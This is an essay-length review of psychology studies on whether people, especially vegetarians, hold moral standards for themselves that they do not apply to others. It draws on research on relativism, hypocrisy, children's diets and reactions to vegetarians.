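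Researchers also need to know whether a participant has in mind the standards of the person acting (agent relativism) or those of the person judging (appraiser relativism). The exploratory study *Agent versus appraiser moral relativism* (Quintelier and colleagues, 2014) addressed this problem. Suppose a man called Ben eats horsemeat in a story. An interviewer can tell which view a participant holds by changing Ben's standards while keeping those of the person judging him the same, and then doing the reverse. If the interviewer changed both at once, a different answer could be due to either.

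A vegetarian with a personal morality would probably look like an agent relativist in such a study, because only agent relativism exempts people from a demand. Suppose she thinks that an ideal of living gently among animals binds anyone who adopts it. She would say that her brother may eat horsemeat now, but that eating it would be wrong if he adopted the ideal. Her answer depends on his standards, as an agent relativist's would. But her rule may still be universal, like the rule that everyone must keep their vows.

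This distinction also matters for philosophy. Quintelier and Fessler point out in *Varying versions of moral relativism* that both defenders and opponents of relativism have argued that moral theories should fit what we know about human psychology. A finding that many people are "relativists" can't help either side much until we know what those people believe and whose conduct they have in mind.

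### People who judge themselves more strictly

In most research on double standards, people are easier on themselves than on others. Lammers, Stapel and Galinsky (2010), in *Power Increases Hypocrisy*, report an exception. In three experiments with 172 Dutch students, they made some students feel powerful and others powerless, for example by having them write about a time when they had power or lacked it. The students then considered speeding when late for an appointment, leaving extra income off a tax return, or keeping a stolen bike that had been abandoned. Half rated how acceptable this would be for other people, and half rated how acceptable it would be for themselves, on a scale from 1 to 9.

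As the researchers had predicted, the students who felt powerful were easier on themselves than on others. But in two of the experiments, those who felt powerless were stricter with themselves, which Lammers and colleagues call "hypercrisy". Across all three experiments, whether powerless students were judging themselves or others accounted for about 8 percent of the variation in their answers, after allowing for differences between the experiments (partial eta squared = 0.08). In a later experiment with 105 students, people who wrote about having power they didn't deserve were also stricter with themselves.

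But no student judged both herself and other people, so the experiments can't show that anyone had a personal morality. Suppose two groups of 100 people differ by 0.8 points on average. Ten people in every hundred might think taking the bike would be completely unacceptable for themselves but fully acceptable for others, a gap of 8 points, while the rest make no distinction. Or eighty in every hundred might be one point stricter with themselves. The average difference is the same in both cases, but only the ten people in the first case exempt others from their standard.

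The students may also have imagined different circumstances. A student judging herself knows whether she could afford a bike. When she judges "someone who needs a bike", she may picture a much poorer person. She would then be applying one standard to two different situations.

A more serious reason for caution is that one of the researchers, Diederik Stapel, committed fraud on a large scale. Investigators found fraud in 55 of his publications, according to the University of Groningen's *Stapel fraud case a catalyst for integrity discussion* (2012). His name on a paper doesn't prove that its data are false. Scientific American reported that hypotheses were rarely refuted in the data that investigators found suspicious. Here, the greater strictness of powerless students surprised the researchers, but their main predictions about power came true in every experiment. It would be unwise to rely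 on these results unless other researchers have reproduced them.

### Moral pragmatism and tolerance

More recent experiments suggest that people can become more tolerant of others without becoming less strict with themselves. Zhang, Tong and Peng (2024), in *Moral Believer or Moral Problem-Solver?*, define moral pragmatism as treating moral beliefs as tools for solving particular problems. They argue that people seemed rigid in earlier studies, including Skitka's, because researchers asked them about abstract beliefs and never explained why someone might disagree.

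In their first experiment, 200 Chinese participants read about birth control, polygamy and land reform. Some read general principles, such as that monogamy is the only acceptable form of marriage. Others read about policies that broke these principles to solve an urgent problem, such as a country that legalized polygamy after losing much of its male population in a war. Those who agreed with what they had read then rated whether it applied to all times, all situations and all cultures.

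On a scale from 1 to 7, supporters of monogamy averaged 5.20 and supporters of the polygamy policy averaged 3.57. The difference was slightly more than one standard deviation (d = 1.02). It was smaller for birth control (d = 0.66) and land reform (d = 0.45).

These participants were judging what governments should do, not what they should do themselves. Someone who would allow polygamy only after a devastating war limits her judgment to certain circumstances, but she can still think that any country in those circumstances may allow it. Hare would have called her principle specific but universal.

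A third experiment, with 300 participants, added a version of the story in which the country kept to monogamy despite its losses. People who agreed with this decision thought it about as universal as the bare statement, with averages of 5.30 and 5.13, compared with 2.93 for legalizing polygamy. So a concrete problem didn't by itself make people's judgments less universal. They seem to have thought legalizing polygamy less universal because it was an emergency measure.

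The second experiment measured tolerance in another 200 people by asking how willing they were to have someone who disagreed with them as, for example, a colleague or a nanny. The 35 people who accepted legalizing polygamy were more willing than the 96 who endorsed monogamy in the abstract (3.72 against 2.43, d = 0.98). But the 65 who read about the war and rejected the policy averaged only 2.34, so thinking about a practical problem evidently doesn't make everyone tolerant.

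The last experiment comes closest to separating standards for oneself from standards for others. Zhang and colleagues had 150 people read a passage about marriage customs that presented morality as absolute, as relative to culture, or as a way of solving problems. They then said how acceptable they would find a roommate who thought polygamy was sometimes all right, and how likely they would be to take advantage of a pricing mistake at an automated checkout.

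| Passage | Accepting the roommate (1–7) | Exploiting the mistake (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Absolutist | 2.16 | 2.54 |
| Relativist | 3.96 | 3.38 |
| Pragmatist | 3.10 | 2.48 |

Which passage people read accounted for about 15 percent of the variation in tolerance and 6 percent in willingness to exploit the mistake. People who read the pragmatist passage were more tolerant than those who read the absolutist one, but no more willing to exploit the mistake. This counts against the suspicion that anyone who is lenient with others must also be lenient with themselves.

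But the participants' tolerance was about marriage, while their honesty was about shopping, so they weren't applying one standard differently to themselves and to others. The roommate also hadn't married anyone, so a participant could accept him and still think, as a tolerant person in Forst's sense would, that it would be wrong for him to take a second wife.

### Asking about both people

To find out whether someone's morality is personal, a researcher could ask her a pair of questions:

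- Would it be morally wrong for you to eat this hamburger?
- Would it be morally wrong for another person to eat it, if that person could just as easily eat something else and knew as much as you do about how the animal lived?

The second question needs its long condition. Without it, a vegetarian might say no only because she pictures someone who is poor, ill or badly informed. The word "wrong" matters too, because if the researcher asked instead whether she would blame the other person, the vegetarian might say no because she thinks he has an excuse.

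Six vegetarians might all say "I don't eat meat, but I don't expect others to do the same." The table shows their probable answers, with those to a typical personal norm item in the first column.

| Her view | Does she feel morally obliged to eat no meat? | Would the other person do wrong? | Would it be morally better if he abstained? |
|---|---|---|---|
| She avoids meat for her health | No | No | No |
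| She thinks eating meat is wrong and keeps quiet | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| She is unsure whether it is wrong | Perhaps | Perhaps | Perhaps |
| She thinks abstaining is good but optional | No | No | Yes |
| She has made a vow | Yes | No | Not necessarily |
| She follows an ideal of her own | Yes | No | Not necessarily |

The question about the other person distinguishes the silent critic from the women with the vow and the ideal, but the personal norm item does not.

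Researchers would need to look at each person's pair of answers, one about themselves and one about someone else, not just the averages. On a scale from 1 (not wrong at all) to 7 (extremely wrong), a person exempts someone else only if their answer about him is at or near 1. A vegetarian who rates eating meat 7 for herself and 5 for another person is stricter with herself, but she still thinks he does wrong.

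People may also adjust their second answer to fit their first. A vegetarian who has just said that it would be very wrong for her to eat the hamburger may notice that exempting others sounds inconsistent, and condemn them to avoid embarrassment. Researchers could reduce this problem by varying the order of the questions or asking them several weeks apart. People would probably also answer more frankly if they were anonymous and the question was about a stranger rather than a brother.

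Asking about an act such as beating a dog would also help. Someone who says this would be wrong for her but not for others may be a relativist about everything, or may not have read the question carefully. Researchers are looking for someone like the vegetarian who condemns anyone who beats a dog but doesn't apply her rule about meat to other people.

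## What do vegetarians think of other people eating meat?

Among psychologists, Karen Hussar and Paul Harris of Harvard University came closest to asking people about both their own meals and other people's, in a study of children. They wanted to know whether a young child could make a moral choice that her parents hadn't made, so they looked for independent vegetarians, children who choose to stop eating meat while growing up in families that eat it. Hussar and Harris reported in *Children Who Choose Not to Eat Meat* (2010) that these children refused meat because of what happens to animals, but didn't mind if other people ate it.

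### Sixteen children and a roast beef sandwich

The first of their two studies involved 48 middle-class American children aged 6 to 10. Sixteen were independent vegetarians, 16 were vegetarians from vegetarian families, and 16 ate meat. An interviewer talked with each child about food until the child named a meat he or she didn't eat, then asked why.

All 16 independent vegetarians mentioned the death or suffering of animals. Only seven of the children from vegetarian families did, while others said that their religion forbade meat or that their family just didn't eat it. None of the meat-eaters mentioned animals. They avoided particular meats because of the taste or, less often, for their health.

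Each child then looked at 12 cards about a schoolchild, called Susan for the girls and Sam for the boys. Three cards showed the character doing something most people consider morally wrong, such as stealing a quarter from a classmate. Three showed the character breaking a convention, such as by eating salad with their fingers. Three showed personal choices, such as colouring a drawing with a purple crayon, and the last three showed the character eating meat. The children rated each act "OK", "a little bad" or "very bad", then rated them all again for a school with no rules.

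The independent vegetarians rated Susan's roast beef sandwich about the same as the purple crayon, rather than more like the theft, which suggests they didn't think their own reason for refusing meat applied to her. The other two groups rated the sandwich the same way, and all three gave similar answers about the school with no rules.

One unlikely explanation, among several that Hussar and Harris considered, is that these children saw the matter as a personal choice, even for themselves. If they had, we would expect them to talk about taste, as the meat-eaters did, but they talked about animals being killed.

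Perhaps the children excused Susan because of what she might believe, such as that animals are meant to be eaten. Earlier research by Wainryb and her colleagues had found that children are more tolerant when they consider the beliefs behind an act. Hussar and Harris doubted that this was the main explanation, since the cards gave no information about Susan's beliefs and no child mentioned them in her defence. But the children had little occasion to defend her, so their not mentioning her beliefs is weaker evidence than it seems. The interviewer asked them why they avoided meat, but apparently not why it was OK for Susan to eat it.

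A third possibility is that the children from meat-eating families were protecting their parents, since condemning Susan for eating meat would mean condemning their parents too. Children from vegetarian families also excused Susan, which counts against this explanation, though they presumably had friends who ate meat and may have been protecting them.

### Susan, Rachel and Lisa

Hussar and Harris preferred the explanation that the children cared about whether a person had committed herself to not eating meat. They tested it in a second study with 17 independent vegetarians, 19 vegetarians from vegetarian families and 19 meat-eaters. Of these 55 children, 24 had taken part in the first study.

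This time each child judged four people. The girls judged Susan, who promised to give up meat because she sees animals as friends and would hate to hurt them; Rachel, who promised not to eat it because she doesn't like the taste; Lisa, who made no such promise; and themselves. The boys judged Sam, Roger, Luke and themselves. Each child rated each person eating five different meats, on a five-step scale from "OK" to "very, very bad". The table shows the typical answers.

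| Who eats the meat? | Independent vegetarians | Vegetarians from vegetarian families | Meat-eating children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Susan, who promised for the animals' sake | Very bad | Very bad | Very bad |
| Rachel, who promised because of the taste | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| Lisa, who never promised | OK | OK | OK |
| The child herself | Very bad | Very bad | OK |

The independent vegetarians judged themselves as severely as they judged Susan, but they excused Lisa. The children from vegetarian families were even harder on themselves than on Susan. Hussar and Harris suggest this may be because they imagined what their parents would say.

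Each of these children judged both themselves and others, unlike the Dutch students, who judged one or the other. Hussar and Harris published averages rather than each child's pair of answers. But "OK" was the lowest possible rating, so if the average rating for Lisa was close to "OK", few of the children can have condemned her. The independent vegetarians are therefore probably the clearest evidence so far that anyone holds a personal morality.

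They seem, though, to have held a rule about commitments. Even the meat-eating children thought that Susan did something very bad, so all three groups seem to have accepted that anyone who has made a promise like hers ought not to eat meat. Like a rule about vows, this rule is universal in Hare's sense, and it doesn't apply to Lisa because she hasn't promised anything.

The promise can't be the whole explanation, because then the children would have judged Rachel as harshly as Susan. Hussar and Harris suggest that the children considered the harm to animals when judging Susan but saw Rachel's choice as a private matter. But an animal also died for Lisa's hamburger, and the meat-eating children saw nothing wrong with eating meat themselves. They may have judged Susan more harshly because she was acting against her conscience, while Rachel was only eating something she had said she wouldn't.

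The study should have included a fifth girl, one who thinks of animals as her friends but has never promised anything. If the children had condemned her as they condemned Susan, it would mean that her beliefs matter more than any promise. The independent vegetarians may have been like this fifth girl, since the card that represented the child said only that the girl in the picture "is you" and didn't mention a promise. If so, they can't excuse Lisa as consistently as someone who has made a vow can, because just believing that eating meat is wrong doesn't explain why Lisa may eat it.

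Hussar and Harris propose that psychologists who sort social judgments into domains should divide moral offences into two categories: acts that are wrong for everyone, and acts that are wrong for oneself because of a moral commitment. It would be more accurate to describe the second category as acts that are wrong for whoever has made the commitment, because the children applied it to Susan as well as to themselves.

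The proposal also describes the children's view but doesn't show that it is consistent with their reasons. One independent vegetarian said that "the animals have a right to live", and we normally think everybody has to respect a right to live, including Lisa. These children had not seen how farmers raise or slaughter animals, and had mostly heard about it from other people, especially other children. Some of them may not yet have considered what their reasons implied about anyone else.

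### German children who said it wasn't okay

A more recent study seems to contradict these findings. In *The association between eating behaviour and moral views on animals*, Bagus, Thiede and colleagues (2026) asked 571 Germans aged 8 to 74 how okay it is to eat animals, on a scale from 1 (really not okay) to 6 (really okay). About a quarter were vegetarians or vegans, who tended to say it was not okay, whatever their age. Even at the age when they were most lenient, the researchers' statistical model estimated that only about 18% of their answers would be on the "okay" side. This estimate is rough, and the true figure could plausibly be about 50%.

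Young children who ate meat also tended to say that eating animals was not okay. Meat-eaters were more likely to approve than disapprove only from about age 10, and the change with age was fastest at around 14. Bagus and colleagues think that adolescents learn more about where meat comes from, feel a conflict between what they eat and what they believe, and often resolve it by changing their beliefs. But the study compared people of different ages at one time, so it can't show that anyone's beliefs changed.

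The American vegetarian children found nothing wrong with Susan's sandwich. The meat-eating children differed between the two countries in the same way as the vegetarian children. Those in the United States said that Susan's sandwich was OK, while the youngest in Germany said that eating animals was not OK. An explanation of the difference between the countries should therefore apply to children on both diets, and not only to how vegetarian children think about other people.

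The wording of the questions could cause this. "Eating animals" reminds a child of the animal, whereas "roast beef sandwich" hardly does. Bagus and colleagues discuss a theory by Piazza and others that young children who eat meat know too little about how food is produced to connect the meat on their plates with their concern for animals. American children do have this concern. *Choosing Not to Eat Meat* (Wilks, Sacchi and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in a later study by Hussar and Harris, both vegetarian and meat-eating children judged harming an animal to be worse than doing the equivalent harm to someone familiar, such as a brother or sister. The same children might well have objected if a card had shown Susan eating a cow.

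The German question also didn't say who was eating. A vegetarian child could have answered it by thinking of her own dinner, or of the millions of animals that people eat every year. She might have said "not okay" because she thinks it bad that people eat animals, much as Harman's pacifists think it bad that others fight, without thinking that a particular person like Lisa did wrong.

The answer options also differed. The German scale had no midpoint, so undecided children had to pick a side, and the researchers counted even a 3 as "not okay". The American children in the first study rated the meat cards alongside cards about stealing and pushing, which probably made eating meat seem more innocent by comparison.

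Country and date are harder to assess. The American study appeared in 2010, and the German children filled in their questionnaires in 2024. Bagus and colleagues cite other studies in which children aged 9 to 12 found eating animals less acceptable than adults did, so their result is unlikely to be a fluke. But those studies are also recent, so we can't tell from them whether children in 2010 would have answered the same question differently.

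The samples are another reason for doubt. The researchers recruited adults online in 2022, partly through forums for vegetarians and vegans, and surveyed children in schools. The vegetarians and vegans were on average nearly 27 years old, so probably few of them were young children. The researchers modelled opinions as changing smoothly with age, so their estimate for vegetarian eight-year-olds may depend partly on older people's answers. They also did not separate children who had chosen to give up meat from those whose parents had decided for them.

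Wording seems the most likely explanation, since it could have affected both vegetarians and meat-eaters. Researchers could test this by asking the same children how okay it is to eat animals and how okay it is for Lisa to eat a hamburger. If vegetarian children objected to the first but not the second, the two studies would not actually conflict.

### How many do it for the animals?

The argument for calling the independent vegetarians' standard moral depends on their reasons. In the 2010 study, all 16 gave animal welfare as a reason. In a recent study by Wilks and colleagues of 64 independent vegetarians aged 8 to 11 in the United States, only 36 (56 percent) gave it as their main reason. Another 14 cited convenience. Four mentioned the environment, which no child in the 2010 study did.

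Chance is unlikely to explain this difference. If the true proportion were 56 percent, all 16 children in a random sample would cite animal welfare only about once in 10,000 samples. But the 2010 sample wasn't random. Hussar and Harris used snowball sampling, in which participants help recruit others, so the children may have learned about vegetarianism from one another and come to share the same reasons.

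The two studies also counted reasons differently. Hussar and Harris counted every reason a child gave, so a child who mentioned both animals and taste counted under both. Wilks and colleagues recorded only one main motive. A child who stopped eating ham because she loved pigs and never much liked ham might have counted as an animal welfare case in 2010 but not in 2026.

Wilks and colleagues also defined vegetarians more loosely. Because independent vegetarians were so hard to find, they accepted children who ate fish or rarely ate meat, if the children had kept to their diet for at least three months. These children's reasons may also have been less strict. Among children from vegetarian families, about 44 percent cited animal welfare in both studies (7 of 16 in 2010 and 39 of 88 in 2026).

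Many children who give up meat against their family's habits do so for moral reasons, but we can't assume that all of them do. Wilks and colleagues surveyed 111 adults who recalled becoming vegetarians on their own before the age of 10, and 92 (83 percent) gave animal welfare as their main reason. The researchers suggest that some may have supplied the moral reason later.

In the newer study, Wilks and colleagues measured traits such as empathy, disgust and how far the children ranked humans above other animals, but not what the children thought of other people eating meat. They write that independently vegetarian children typically think eating meat is morally wrong. In the 2010 study, the children thought it was wrong for themselves and for Susan, but not for Lisa.

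### What adults say about their own diets

Adult vegetarians have had more time than eight-year-olds to think about what their reasons imply about others. Psychologists often cite *Moralization and Becoming a Vegetarian* (Rozin, Markwith and Stoess, 1997) on how these adults view other people eating meat. Hussar and Harris, for example, cite it as showing that adults who avoid meat for moral reasons tend to object when others eat it.

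Rozin and colleagues say that moral vegetarians "show some concern that other people eat meat", while people who avoid meat for their health are less disturbed by this. They make this claim in their introduction, while explaining the difference between the two kinds of vegetarian, but they didn't test it in their questionnaire. The questionnaire covered reasons for avoiding meat, which animal foods people rejected, and how they reacted to meat's taste, smell and look. It went to people who had answered advertisements at an American university and to customers at a natural-food store. Just over 100 of the replies were suitable for analysis.

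They did find that people who had become vegetarian for moral reasons were more disgusted by meat, and rejected a wider range of animal foods, than those who had done so for their health. The moral vegetarians may also have felt more strongly about what others ate, but their disgust doesn't show this, because a person can be disgusted by the thought of eating something without thinking others are wrong to eat it.

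Some of the reasons people gave for avoiding meat suggest what they think of others who eat it. More than half of the sample agreed that they avoided meat because it violates the animal's rights. People with stronger moral or ecological reasons were also much more likely to agree that meat makes people behave more like animals, makes violence easier or changes their personalities for the worse (the correlation was 0.77). These are claims about everyone who eats meat. A vegetarian who believes that meat violates animals' rights has a reason to think that her brother does wrong when he orders a steak, while the claims about behavior and personality commit her only to thinking that the steak is bad for him.

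In *On the moralization of vegetarianism and differences between health and moral vegetarians*, Leong, Chan and colleagues plan to repeat this study with a larger sample of 830 American adults. Their hypotheses concern the number of reasons people give, the foods they reject and their disgust at meat. None is about whether moral vegetarians condemn other people, so the claim that psychologists often cite would remain untested even if every hypothesis were supported.

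Interviews and open questions can help show how far people think their moral standards extend, because they let people describe those standards in their own words. In *An Important Part of Who I am*, Cruwys, Norwood and colleagues (2020) asked people on several kinds of restricted diet what helped them keep to it. Ethical concerns were the most common answer among both vegetarians (47 percent) and vegans (81 percent). One vegetarian reported feeling "very guilty and disgusted" after eating meat, as we would expect if she held herself to a moral standard.

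A vegan in the same study said that eating non-vegan food "would be betraying myself", which sounds like a personal ideal. Another called the whole meat industry evil. We can't tell from this what the speaker thought of ordinary customers, since someone can condemn an industry and think its customers have been misled. Cruwys and colleagues were studying why people keep to diets, and didn't ask whether anyone else ought to follow one.

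### The reproach that meat-eaters expect

Psychologists have found out much more about what meat-eaters think vegetarians think of them than about what vegetarians actually think. In *Do-Gooder Derogation*, Minson and Monin (2011) asked 47 American students who ate meat to rate the morality of various people from −3 (extremely immoral) to +3 (extremely moral), with 0 as average. The students also guessed how most vegetarians would answer.

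| Whose morality? | Students' own rating | Rating they expected from vegetarians |
|---|---|---|
| Most vegetarians | 0.53 | 2.02 |
| Most non-vegetarians | 0.21 | −0.87 |
| The student | 1.60 | −0.47 |

The students thought vegetarians slightly more moral than other people, by 0.32 points. They expected vegetarians to put the difference at 2.89 points, about nine times as large. The more superior they expected vegetarians to feel, the more negative the words they associated with them (r = −0.52). Nearly half of the students listed at least one negative word, such as "preachy" or "self-righteous". One added that vegetarians could eat whatever they liked but shouldn't give other people a hard time about their food.

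A second study suggests that expecting reproach contributes to this dislike. Minson and Monin gave 255 students the same questionnaire in two orders. Students who first guessed how vegetarians would judge them rated vegetarians more negatively than students who rated vegetarians first, with averages of 3.79 and 3.62 on a seven-point scale where higher numbers were more negative. The difference is small, but it came only from thinking about vegetarians' judgment earlier.

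Minson and Monin explain why a vegetarian who says nothing can still seem to be criticizing the people around her. They hold that moral rules apply to everyone by definition, citing Frankena and Turiel. If so, anyone who gives a moral reason for refusing meat implies that people who eat it are doing wrong. Her brother reasons this way when he hears her order the risotto and feels accused. But if her morality is personal, he has mistaken her choice for an accusation.

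A meat eater may find some reasons for veganism more threatening than others. Judge, Fernando and Tan (2019), in *Derogation of Morally-Motivated Minorities*, found that people expected more reproach from a vegan who gave deontological reasons, which concern duties, than from one who gave consequentialist reasons. This makes some sense, because someone who says that killing animals is wrong seems to be stating a rule for everyone, while someone who says she wants to reduce suffering could be describing a personal goal. Her reason may still apply to others too.

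Vegetarians may condemn meat-eating less than other people expect. Hussar and Harris say that Monin (2007), in *Holier than me?*, a short review of how people react to those who seem morally better than they are, found vegetarians to be more tolerant of meat-eating than non-vegetarians predicted. *Why We Hate Moral Crusaders* (Pollock, 2011), a post on a popular blog, also cites Monin for the claim that vegetarians aren't nearly as judgmental as meat-eaters think.

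The 2011 experiments can't confirm this, because Minson and Monin left vegetarians out of both. The students expected vegetarians to give most non-vegetarians a rating of −0.87, which is a little below average and far from "extremely immoral". Vegetarians might have given that rating if asked, but it would measure what they thought of people's morality in general. A vegetarian could think her brother is a better person than she is and still think he does wrong by eating pork.

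Later studies have mostly examined how much people like vegetarians and vegans. Guidetti, Graziani and Cavazza (2022) describe research by MacInnis and Hodson in which meat-eaters viewed them at least as negatively as some groups that are often targets of prejudice. In a study reported in *Moralistic impressions help explain the reduced social attractiveness of vegetarians and vegans*, Dolan (2021) attributes part of this negative view to the impression that they are moralistic.

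Some vegetarians, like some meat-eaters, react negatively to people who seem stricter than they are. In *Non-Speciesist Language Conveys Moral Commitments to Animals and Evokes Do-Gooder Derogation*, Leach and Dhont studied how 1,409 British adults reacted to people who call an animal "someone" instead of "something". Meat-eaters were less keen to get to know such a person, and so were vegetarians who eat eggs or dairy products. Vegetarians may therefore know from experience what it is like to suspect that someone disapproves of what they eat.

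### Volunteers and polite answers

The 17 independent vegetarians in the second American study are fairly convincing evidence that some children would condemn themselves for eating meat but excuse others for it. The sample is too small to show whether most independent vegetarians hold this view, let alone most vegetarians.

Recruitment could also bias the results in either direction. Families may be more willing to recommend a vegetarian child who accepts their eating meat than one who condemns them for it. Some children do react harshly, as Kohlberg's four-year-old son did when he heard about a seal hunt and offered to eat the hunters. Bagus and colleagues recruited some of their adults from vegetarian forums, whose users may be more likely than other vegetarians to think that everyone should give up meat.

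Politeness may also keep children from criticizing meat eating when an adult asks them about it face to face. The children in the second American study were willing to say that Susan had done something very bad, but she had broken a promise, and criticizing that would not insult their parents. It would be harder to say the same of Lisa, who eats meat as most families do. The German children wrote their answers down, which may have made disapproval easier to express.

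Adults have more reason to be careful about what they say. A vegetarian who knows that people expect her to be self-righteous can make dinner more pleasant by saying that she doesn't judge anyone. She may mean it, or she may just want to change the subject. Researchers could question vegetarians anonymously and ask meat-eaters to predict their answers. This would show whether meat-eaters expect too much condemnation or whether vegetarians do condemn them but hide it.
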